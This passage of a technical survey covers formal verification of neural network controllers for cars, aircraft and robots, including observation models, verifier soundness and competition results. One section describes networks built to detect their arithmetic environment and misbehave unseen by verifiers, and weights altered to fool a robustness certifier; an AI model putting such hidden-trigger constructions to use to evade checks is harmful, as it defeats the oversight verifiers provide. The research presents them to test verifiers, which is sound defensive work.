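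A wider envelope usually needs longer formulas because it must distinguish situations that a cruder rule treats alike. The car's envelope needs only a few conditions, while the queries for the vertical aircraft networks contain up to 112, nested up to nine levels deep. A wider envelope also lets the vehicle operate closer to its physical limits, which leaves less safety margin if the brakes are weaker than modeled.

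Simplifying the formulas has the opposite effect. Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied a small network that avoids a pursuing aircraft in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. They divided the states into 23.2 million cells and found about 185,000 critical ones, where the choice of command decides whether the aircraft can still escape. To keep the check simple, they replaced the curved limits on safe commands with a constant value in each cell. They could prove only 21,400 of the critical cells safe. Most of the others contained a counterexample, but some of these counterexamples may be commands that the exact limits would have permitted. Only 9.9% of randomly chosen encounters entered a critical cell.

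When a property is violated, engineers therefore still need to look for an actual collision. This second step confirmed the six unsafe aircraft cases, each of which has a concrete run that ends in a near collision. The assumptions about the surroundings also matter. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V nevertheless found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. These commands lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when the wind is random.

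If the network fails and retraining does not help, engineers can add a monitor that checks each command against the permitted-command condition while the vehicle is driving and replaces every forbidden one. In the highway study, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard, but it did not crash with such a monitor.

### Learned barrier certificates

Both VerSAILLE and the strip example depend on a person, or a program such as CESAR, to find the invariant. Barrier certificates offer a way to learn it. As Mandal and colleagues explain, a barrier function gives every state a number. The number is above a threshold in all unsafe states, and the vehicle can never pass from below the threshold to above it, so the states below the threshold form an invariant. A Lyapunov barrier function also requires the number to keep falling until the vehicle reaches its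 goal. Mandal and colleagues used one to obtain a spacecraft controller with two layers of 20 neurons that provably behaves safely when the spacecraft starts within 5 m of the target, instead of the original 150 m.

A learned barrier function is itself a neural network and may be wrong. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) notes that the states such a function marks as safe may not form an invariant, so a verifier has to check the function before anyone relies on it. Unlike a symbolic proof of an envelope, this check applies only to the vehicle model it uses.

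In 2024, Teuber and colleagues described this verification as limited to very small networks when the vehicle moves in continuous time. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, have since verified a barrier function with 512 neurons in 145 seconds. A smaller one with 128 neurons took 36 minutes because the program had to examine three million regions instead of about nine thousand. These networks are certificates, so verifying one proves only that in each state at least one command keeps the vehicle within the invariant. A neural controller still needs its own proof that it chooses such a command.

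## Properties over lidar readings and camera images

Rules for safe motion refer to distances and speeds, but many navigation networks take lidar readings or camera pixels as input. A property for a verifier therefore has to specify which readings or images it covers, and the two obvious ways to choose them both fail.

One is to cover every conceivable reading. Suppose the Turtlebot's three forward beams, 30° apart, all hit the same flat wall. If r₀ is the central reading and r₁ and r₂ are the readings on either side, geometry requires

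1/r₁ + 1/r₂ = √3/r₀

Three readings of 0.5 m don't satisfy this equation, so no flat wall can produce them. If the beams always hit a single flat wall, nearly all combinations of three readings are impossible. A network that steers badly only on impossible readings is harmless, but the verifier would still report a violation. The problem is worse for images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that a verifier always produces counterexamples if every pixel can take any value. Experts rejected these counterexample images, some of which had no texture, because they were so unlike real ones.

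The other option is to verify the property only on recorded readings. This avoids false alarms, but the proof does not cover the unrecorded readings that the vehicle will encounter.

### The observation model

An observation model describes which readings can arise from which physical situations. Write O(s) for the set of readings that are possible in state s, where the state includes positions and speeds. One state can produce many readings, because lighting, surfaces and sensor noise vary. With the invariant I and the permitted-command condition C from the previous section, the verifier has to settle this question:

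Is there a state s and a reading o in O(s) such that I(s) is true and C(s, N(o)) is false?

If O(s) includes readings that never occur in state s, the verifier may raise false alarms. If it leaves out readings that do occur, the verifier may return "holds" for a dangerous network. The same reading can also occur in several states, and the network's command for that reading then has to be safe in all of them.

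Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between a problem and its representation as network inputs. The specification language *Vehicle* (2024) helps to bridge this gap by letting an engineer write safety conditions in units such as metres. The engineer also supplies the function that converts physical quantities into network inputs. This function only rescales numbers when the controller receives distances and speeds, but for a lidar or camera it must include an observation model, which the engineer has to obtain elsewhere.

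### What a lidar cannot detect

At a distance of 0.5 m, the Turtlebot's beams are 0.26 m apart, so a chair leg can stand between two of them without affecting any reading. Driving closer may not reveal the leg. If it is 3 cm thick and its centre is 2 to 6 cm to one side of the robot's line of travel, the robot's body hits it before any beam does. Turning on the spot doesn't reveal the leg either, because after each 30° turn the beams point in the same directions as before.

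Whatever the readings, there could therefore be a hidden leg in front of the robot. If the observation model allows such legs, a network can satisfy the strip-clear property only by never stepping forward. Engineers can either assume there are no thin obstacles, which restricts where the robot may operate, or add beams. To be certain of detecting a 3 cm leg centred 0.5 m away, the robot would need beams at most 3.4° apart, which means more than 50 across the half-circle instead of seven.

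The sensor's range causes a similar problem. Under the passive rule, the example robot travelling at 1 m/s needs 1.804 m of clearance before it may accelerate. If its lidar has a range of 1 m, an obstacle 1.6 m away produces the same readings as an empty hall. The readings can never show that the robot has enough clearance, so only a network that never accelerates at this speed complies.

Retraining cannot solve this problem, but engineers can install a lidar with a longer range or keep the robot below 0.59 m/s, where 1 m of clearance is enough. If they know that all obstacles are stationary, they can use the static rule, which requires only 0.654 m of clearance.

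### Dividing a known map into regions

If engineers have an exact map, they can calculate the readings. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, did this for a robot that moves among polygonal obstacles and has lidar beams in all directions. A small movement can shift a beam from one obstacle to another and change its reading abruptly. But while the beam stays on one straight edge, the reading has a simple formula. If the edge lies on the line a·z = c, the robot is at position p and the beam points in direction u, the reading is

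r = (c − a·p) / (a·u)

If the robot never turns, u is constant and the reading is a linear function of position.

Sun and colleagues therefore divide the floor into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge. Their program draws a line from every obstacle corner backwards along each beam direction until the line meets another obstacle or the outer wall. A beam switches edges at these lines, so they are the boundaries of the regions. With 8 corners and 8 beams there are 111 regions. With 12 corners and 298 beams there are 142,487, which the program computed in 87 seconds.

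Within a region, the readings are linear in the position, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the robot's motion is also linear, a solver can decide whether the network could take the robot from one region to another in a single step. The program divides the other parts of the state, such as speed, into small cubes. It marks the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, then repeatedly adds every region from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, until it finds no more. A robot that starts in any remaining region avoids the obstacles at every future time step.

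Analyzing the network takes the longest. The program took less than three seconds to find that only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in a 32-neuron network were possible within one region. The same analysis of a single region took three and a half hours for a network with 182 neurons in two layers. Sun and colleagues timed these stages separately and did not report the safe starting positions for a complete workspace.

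The proof applies to only one map. The program needs the position of every corner of every obstacle, so moving an obstacle invalidates the result. The robot must also keep a fixed heading, as a quadrotor can, and its lidar must be free of errors. A version of the method might handle the Turtlebot, which turns only in steps of 30°, so its beams always point in one of 12 directions. But that version would still need a map, and the Turtlebot is supposed to work without one.

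### A verified car in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) presents an observation model for the lidar on a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns freely in a hallway with right-angle bends. Each reading is the distance to a wall divided by the cosine of an angle that depends on the car's heading, or 5 m if the beam meets nothing within that range. When a beam runs almost parallel to a wall, a tiny uncertainty in the heading makes the reading very uncertain. The verifier has to follow both cases when a beam could hit either of two walls.

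Researchers trained 12 neural controllers for a car, each using 21 lidar beams, and asked the verifier Verisig to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. Verisig succeeded for seven of the controllers. It could also handle most of the starting positions for one controller with 41 beams, but it could not handle either of the two controllers with 61. The real scanner has 1,081 beams. Verisig spent only about 10% of its computing time on the network and the rest on the models of the car and its lidar.

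Ivanov and colleagues then tested each of the 12 controllers on the real car, with ten runs per controller in each version of the hallway. With most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. In the unmodified hallway, it avoided them in only 76 of 120. When a surface reflects a beam away, the lidar fails to detect that surface. The observation model does not include this fault, so the safety proofs are valid only for the modeled hallway. One controller that Verisig had proved safe crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway, and another crashed in eight.

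Simulations with five missing beams near the bend produced similar crashes, so engineers could add this fault to the observation model. But the controller would then have to handle the missing beams, and Ivanov and colleagues could not train one that did.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) verifies a similar car without modelling individual lidar beams. A neural network and a filter estimate the car's position from the lidar scan, and the verifier uses bounds on the estimation error. These bounds are statistical, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

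### Checks around single photographs

Even stating the precondition is difficult for camera images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a rule about all images that show a car 5 m ahead. These images also vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, so nobody can define the set with mathematical precision.

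Many researchers therefore check only local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image x₀ must not change the output much:

If no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, then no output of N(x) differs from N(x₀) by more than δ.

The precondition is a box around x₀, which standard verifiers accept.

In a 2024 study at Maynooth University, *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues tried to verify this property for a small robot that follows a track made of Lego road plates. They trained a network with 234,136 parameters on 385 photographs. The network takes a grey-scale image of 112 × 112 pixels and outputs the coordinates of the centre of the track.

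None of the tools proved the property. ERAN returned "unknown", Reluplex and BaB did not support the network's operations, and nnenum stopped with an error. α,β-CROWN was unsuitable without changes because the network outputs coordinates instead of choosing a category. NNV calculated bounds on the output for one photograph. With ε = 0.001, the bounds on the horizontal coordinate were 9 and 107. With ε = 0.01, the bounds on both coordinates were 1 and 112, which covers practically the whole image. The bounds were just as wide for a second network, which Bukhari and colleagues had trained to satisfy the robustness property.

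Bukhari and colleagues concluded that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds alone are inconclusive because NNV may have overestimated the range of outputs.

Even a successful proof would have been weak evidence of safety. Local robustness compares the output with N(x₀), not with the true centre of the track, so a network can satisfy it while being wrong about the photograph. The proof would also cover only images close to the chosen photographs, and Bukhari and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no real guarantees for unseen data.

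Small pixel changes also poorly describe how a camera image changes when a vehicle moves. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. A box of pixel values large enough to contain the new image would also contain so many other images that checking a property over the whole box would be meaningless.

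### Learning to recognise the precondition

Cheng and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi that takes images of the road and suggests the next point for a car to drive to. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Since they could not define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels, they used labelled examples to train a second network to recognise it.

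This classifier takes as input the values of neurons in one of the last layers of the Audi network, not the image itself. Both the classifier's output and the suggested point depend on these values, so the verifier can ignore the millions of pixels and the earlier layers. It only has to determine whether any combination of neuron values makes the classifier output "bends right" while the Audi network suggests steering far left.

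If the neurons could take any value, the verifier would again find unrealistic counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the neuron values for images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They limited the search to the recorded range of each neuron and, where necessary, of the differences between neighbouring neurons. While the car is driving, a monitor has to raise a warning whenever the values leave these ranges, because the proof no longer applies.

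Within these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead, and suspected a weakness in the network itself. For other preconditions, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, the classifier was barely better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contained information that the network did not need for its output.

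The proof depends on the classifier as well as on the recorded ranges. If the classifier fails to recognise a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the classifier misses, and their guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. The guarantee also requires that the network behaved safely on every training image that the classifier missed. Even then, it covers only single decisions and does not show that the car stays on the road.

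### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Analysing a whole journey requires knowing which images the camera could produce at each position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network trained to generate these images. The controller it studies keeps an aircraft near the centre of a runway while it taxis. A second network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing camera's image, reduced to 8 × 16 pixels, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a steering angle.

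The generator was trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 m of runway. Its four inputs are the sideways position, the heading and two latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same sideways position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input produces a single network that needs no camera. A verifier can handle this network's four inputs far more easily than the controller's 128 pixels.

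Katz, Corso and colleagues then divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and applied the cell-by-cell method that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for aircraft collision avoidance. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn back. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

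This proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. To test how well these images represent real ones, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. The test exposed a poor generator that left out large parts of the centreline dashes. But the test cannot detect conditions missing from the training images, such as other weather or times of day.

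The range chosen for the latent variables also affects which images the proof covers. The generator often produced strange artefacts near the extremes of the original range, −1 to 1, so the researchers narrowed it to −0.8 to 0.8. This removed unrealistic images from the analysis, but it could also have removed some realistic ones.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues applied the same approach to a car that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. They divided distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. In simulation, they found unsafe runs from 3,463 of these cells. When they analyzed the system one control step at a time, they could not prove any of the other cells safe, even for an almost stationary car far from the obstacle. Such a car barely moves in a 0.05-second step, but the analysis rounds its new position up to whole cells, so the set of possible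 positions grows by a cell with each step until it reaches the obstacle.

Combining three steps into one larger network reduced this error enough to prove 2,669 cells safe, but 38.7% remained inconclusive. When Cai and colleagues reduced the controller's rate from 20 to 10 actions per second, the inconclusive share fell to 7.4%, even though the car became slightly less safe in simulation. Most of the inconclusive results were therefore due to the verification method rather than the car's behavior.

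Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since reached a conclusive verdict on every cell. They first search each cell for a crash by simulation, then calculate forwards from the remaining cells. Where the forward calculation is not precise enough, they also calculate backwards from the collision states and check whether the two resulting sets of states overlap. The backward calculation settled 3,774 cells. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

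| Image source | Analysis | Safe | Unsafe | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Same generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour image model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The program had not yet fully analysed most of the inconclusive cells in the last row. This row uses a new kind of image model, in which each latent variable is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, with a specified range. A proof therefore covers a known set of physical conditions, whereas the latent variables of the earlier generators have no clear physical meaning. The new model's images were also closer to the simulator's, with a structural similarity of 0.823 (1 means identical), compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour generator.

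Conditions in the model can change at every step, so a run that ends in a crash may involve lighting that jumps 20 times per second. A cell can therefore count as unsafe even if the car would be safe in steady light. Akinwande and colleagues also trained and tested the model only on simulated images, and they have no formal guarantee that it matches a real camera.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so their model produces exactly one image for each state. They trained it to produce images that resemble the camera's and make the controller choose the same action. In a braking task and three simple control tasks, the resulting bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conventional generator. But a model with one image per state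 cannot represent changes in weather or lighting, so the proofs do not cover them. In the braking task, journeys simulated with the model's images also differed from those with the original images by an average of 4.45% of the range of distances and speeds.

Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into objects and specify how each one moves in the image when the state changes, instead of using a learned image model. In a two-link robot arm, for example, one link rotates around a fixed point and the other around the end of the first. Their program calculates limits on the brightness of every pixel and passes them to a verifier. The limits are guaranteed to hold if the description of the scene is correct. They tested the method on three simple simulated tasks, including this arm. Each task has a few known objects that move in known ways, unlike a street, which contains many objects that nobody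 can describe in advance.

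## When a verifier's answer is conclusive

Even after an engineer has decided which readings a property covers, a verifier's answer of "holds" may not be conclusive. The verifier's method may miss violations, its code may contain a bug, or the network it analysed may produce slightly different outputs from the network on the vehicle.

### What each verdict proves

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property the network violates. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns the correct verdict, either "holds" or "violated".

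Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers every query with "inconclusive" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a weaker definition of completeness, under which a verifier only has to return "holds" for every property that holds. A program that spends a minute looking for a counterexample and returns "holds" if it finds none is complete by that definition, even if it misses violations.

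SobolBox, an entrant in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, works in a similar way. It samples a network's outputs, uses optimisation to push the most extreme ones further, and returns "holds" if the resulting range contains no forbidden output. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, 115 of them were right and none was wrong, but the judges penalised two of its 21 answers on a set of image generators.

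| Verdict | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holds, from a sound verifier | No input in the precondition produces a forbidden output | All inputs outside the precondition |
| Violated, with a counterexample | At least one input in the precondition produces a forbidden output | How many others do, and whether the vehicle ever meets one |
| Inconclusive | Nothing | Whether the property holds |

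One counterexample refutes a property, however the verifier found it, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A "holds" verdict is much harder to check because it concerns every input. Exhaustive testing works for very small problems. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran networks with a single input on every 32-bit floating-point number between −2 and 3. The Turtlebot's network has nine inputs, which is too many to test exhaustively. A 32-bit format has 8.4 million values between 0.5 and 1 alone, so nine inputs in that range have about 2 × 10⁶² combinations.

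A property can also hold for a trivial reason. If a typo puts a beam's lower limit above its upper limit, X is empty and every network satisfies the property. Engineers can catch this by running the same query with a Y that contains all outputs. The verifier must then return "violated" unless X is empty.

### From a violated property to a collision

A counterexample refutes the property, but not necessarily the safety of the vehicle, which Marzari and colleagues treat as a separate question about whole journeys. To refute that as well, an engineer has to show three more things:

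1. A physical situation can produce the input.
2. The vehicle can get into that situation from a permitted start, with the same network steering.
3. The run then ends in a collision.

The Turtlebot's harmless step past a small obstacle fails the third test, and the mistakes a cautious controller would make in states it never enters fail the second.

The most direct evidence is a replay, in which the engineer puts the vehicle model in the starting state, lets the deployed network steer, and checks whether the run ends in a collision. A replay is essential if the search used a simplified controller, as Bak and Tran's did.

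A counterexample can fail to replay even when it involves only a single decision. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier verification competition into C, which is used to program many small controllers, and re-ran the counterexamples for 208 violated properties. For two properties, one about a ground robot's navigation, none of the counterexamples produced a violation in the C version. They dropped both properties from their test set because a failed replay does not show that a property holds.

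### Why some queries stay inconclusive

Loose bounds are one cause. In the earlier example with two scores, plain intervals needed more pieces the closer the scores were. Now suppose the property holds but allows ties, and the scores tie at one input. The intervals on the piece around that input overlap however small the piece is, so the splitting never ends. Splitting on ReLUs does end, because a network has only finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Marzari and colleagues therefore list Marabou, which searches these combinations, as complete. They qualify the completeness of α,β-CROWN, saying it may depend on exhaustive splitting or an exact solver for linear constraints.

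A complete method can still run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers while preparing a benchmark for the 2026 competition. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it timed out on 2,994 queries, about 5%.

Other queries fail because they include something the verifier does not support. Bright, another entrant, handles only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. Agate did not support strict inequalities at the time of the competition, which ruled out even a simple query such as "does forward ever score higher than both turns?"

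An inconclusive result may not reflect how the network behaves. A tool called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. It replaces ReLUs that cannot switch within the precondition with ones that can, which gives the verifier more cases to consider.

Engineers should therefore treat a timeout, like those in the Turtlebot's cycle queries, as a missing proof, not a pass. Better software may settle the question later. Katz and colleagues got no answer for five of their ACAS Xu queries in 2017, but in the 2026 competition three verifiers settled all 186 queries about these networks, with the property holding in 139 and violated in 47.

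### How hard the problem is

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but any method that always finds one quickly when it exists could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

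The proof of hardness turns such a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes the neuron

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c)

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To exclude fractions, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The formula can be true exactly when some input makes all these values zero, and finding out whether such an input exists is a verification query. Manino and colleagues used this construction to build test cases with known answers. They also corrected an earlier version, which failed to exclude fractions.

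If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no verifier can be fast on every network. A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant.

OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the algorithm solves 3-SAT and its variants with longer clauses but does not speed up other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating network verification into 3-SAT would also add too many variables, because the translation would have to encode every weighted sum bit by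 bit.

Even for 3-SAT, the algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and that no computer could store a larger formula.

The refutation removes the main reason for believing that verification must take exponential time in the worst case, but it does not make verifiers faster. Marzari and colleagues describe the worst case as exponential, which is true of the methods in use but has not been proven for all methods. The ACAS Xu results also show that the worst case is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify a particular controller.

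### Exact arithmetic and the program on the vehicle

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the program on the vehicle uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. This rounding can break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. For example, some networks replace ReLU with SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

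Results can also depend on the number format and the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same calculation gives 1.

Szász and colleagues used sums like this to build networks that detect the environment they are running in. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that compute such a sum. If the result matches a chosen environment, the neurons make the network misclassify the digit. One modified network recognised 98.11% of the digits in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The output of another depended on the order in which the software adds numbers. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, it was right 98.11% of the time when it processed images in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

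They then tested eight verifiers that are sound in theory. None reliably detected the hidden behaviour in the network that reacts to the number format, and all eight missed it in a network that reacts to a rare order of addition. No environment in the study used that order, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still allow for it, because engineers can rarely list every order their hardware and software might use.

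One way to close the gap is to verify the program instead of the formula. Manino and colleagues tested this approach with eight general-purpose C verifiers, which model 32-bit arithmetic exactly. Their benchmark has 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks. Each verifier had 900 seconds and 15 GB of memory per program.

On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. The table shows the four with the most correct answers:

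| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Missed violations | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |

The 3% looks small only because most runs gave no answer. Across all eight verifiers, 22% of the definite verdicts were wrong. Nearly all of these were false alarms, which a replay would expose. The ten missed violations are more dangerous because an engineer would have no reason to look further.

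Many of the false alarms came from calls to mathematical functions whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer errors. But size remained an obstacle. The benchmark includes 331 programs with networks from control and motion-prediction problems, such as docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven verifiers solved none.

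### Proofs that allow for rounding

Szász and colleagues also describe when bounds are reliable for a deployed program. The program must always perform its operations in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same number format and rounding rules. This is realistic for a small network on a simple processor, but much harder on a graphics processor, where the order can vary from run to run.

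The alternative is to bound the rounding error separately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for a fast robustness check. The check uses a number L that limits how quickly the winning score's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead at an image exceeds L·ε, then in exact arithmetic no change of size ε can alter the network's choice. Murray's version also requires the lead to cover the largest possible rounding error anywhere within distance ε of the image.

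To test whether this extra requirement matters, Murray attacked an existing, formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, the attack found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and it found none for any test image at the usual values of ε.

Murray then altered the weights of the digit-recognition network so that large numbers cancel in its last layer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the old certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those approvals were false, and at least 370 were false for a network that recognises small colour photographs. Murray's certifier rejects every certificate that the attacks refuted. The certifier's theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program is unverified Python.

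Rounding is therefore a small risk for engineers who train their own network, but a serious one when the weights come from a supplier they do not trust.

A steering property can use the same idea. If rounding can shift each score by at most e, the engineer uses the verifier to prove that the score for turn exceeds the score for forward by more than 2e. The deployed network then also scores turn higher. The margin that Amir and colleagues used for the Turtlebot was applied in the opposite direction, so it made each violation more certain but weakened a "holds" verdict.

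### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The yearly competition shows how often current verifiers make mistakes. It has grown quickly, from 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, to 24 in 2026, with 3,373 queries. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. The last column of the table counts wrong answers and "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample:

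| Verifier | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94% of the queries. Agate's penalties came largely from a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 94 are more instructive, because Marzari and colleagues list its method as sound and complete. Those terms describe an algorithm, and a program that implements the algorithm can still return wrong answers.

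The judges replay every counterexample in a fixed reference program. Before 2026, they accepted inputs slightly outside the precondition, so a counterexample to a property about obstacles within 18.5 cm could have used an obstacle marginally farther away. One verifier could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges would have had to accept both answers. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the judges do not use the result against a verifier that returned "holds".

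The judges usually have no list of correct answers, so they discover a wrong "holds" only if another verifier finds a counterexample. If every verifier misses the violation, none is penalised, so the table may undercount errors. Two benchmarks reduce this problem. One contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the other consists of logical formulas with known answers, encoded as networks.

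Testing on problems with known answers has already exposed a serious bug. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, a verifier they help develop, and found up to 295 wrong verdicts in a single version. The cause was a faulty algorithm that no one had noticed until the group released the first edition of its benchmark. The 2024 version of ESBMC made no errors, but the 2025 version made ten.

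### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also supply evidence for "holds", in the form of a proof that a much simpler program checks. Take the controller with the scores ReLU(f) for forward and ReLU(f + 0.1) for turn, where f runs from 0 to 0.5. A violation requires forward to equal or exceed turn. The proof has three cases:

| Case | Inequalities | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| Turn inactive | 0 ≥ f + 0.1 and f ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0.1 |
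| Turn active, forward inactive | 0 ≥ f + 0.1 and f ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0.1 |
| Both active | f ≥ f + 0.1 | 0 ≥ 0.1 |

The inequalities in the first row mean that turn's ReLU is inactive, and those in the second mean that a forward score of zero is at least as high as the turn score. Every case ends in a contradiction, so no violation exists. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover all possibilities and then add up the inequalities, which it can do with exact fractions.

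The method works for any ReLU network because whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction. The verifier does the hard work of finding the cases and the multipliers. If a bug in the verifier makes the proof wrong, the proof fails the check. This check matters more for software that no human has written line by line, such as Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool.

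Such a proof must list every case, so it becomes long if the verifier splits many times. It also covers only the network and property that the checker receives, so it cannot reveal that an engineer has entered the safe outputs as Y. The competition does not yet require proofs for "holds" verdicts, but its organisers call this a long-term goal.

### Conditions for a conclusive verdict

A "violated" verdict about a network is conclusive if the counterexample lies exactly within the precondition and the deployed program, run on that input, produces a forbidden output. A "holds" verdict has to meet five conditions:

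1. The precondition contains at least one input, and Y contains the forbidden outputs. Engineers can test Y on a tiny network that they know to be unsafe.
2. The verifier's method is sound for every operation in the network.
3. If the verifier or the engineer divided the precondition into parts, every part ended in "holds". A timeout on one part leaves the whole property unproved.
4. The deployed program uses the same weights and input scaling as the verified network, and the proof allows for its rounding.
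5. An independent program has checked the proof. If the verifier cannot produce one, agreement from a second verifier that uses a different method is weaker but still useful evidence.

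## Measuring how much of the input space is unsafe

A conclusive "violated" verdict doesn't show how much of the input space is unsafe. A verifier would return the same verdict for a network that breaks a property only in a small region around the counterexample and for one that breaks it across half of the precondition. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to verdicts that only indicate whether a violation exists. An engineer needs to know the size and location of the unsafe region to choose between the two networks or decide what to retrain.

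The unsafe region is the set of all inputs x in the precondition X for which N(x) lies in Y. The violation rate is the share of the precondition that this region takes up:

violation rate = volume of the unsafe region / volume of X

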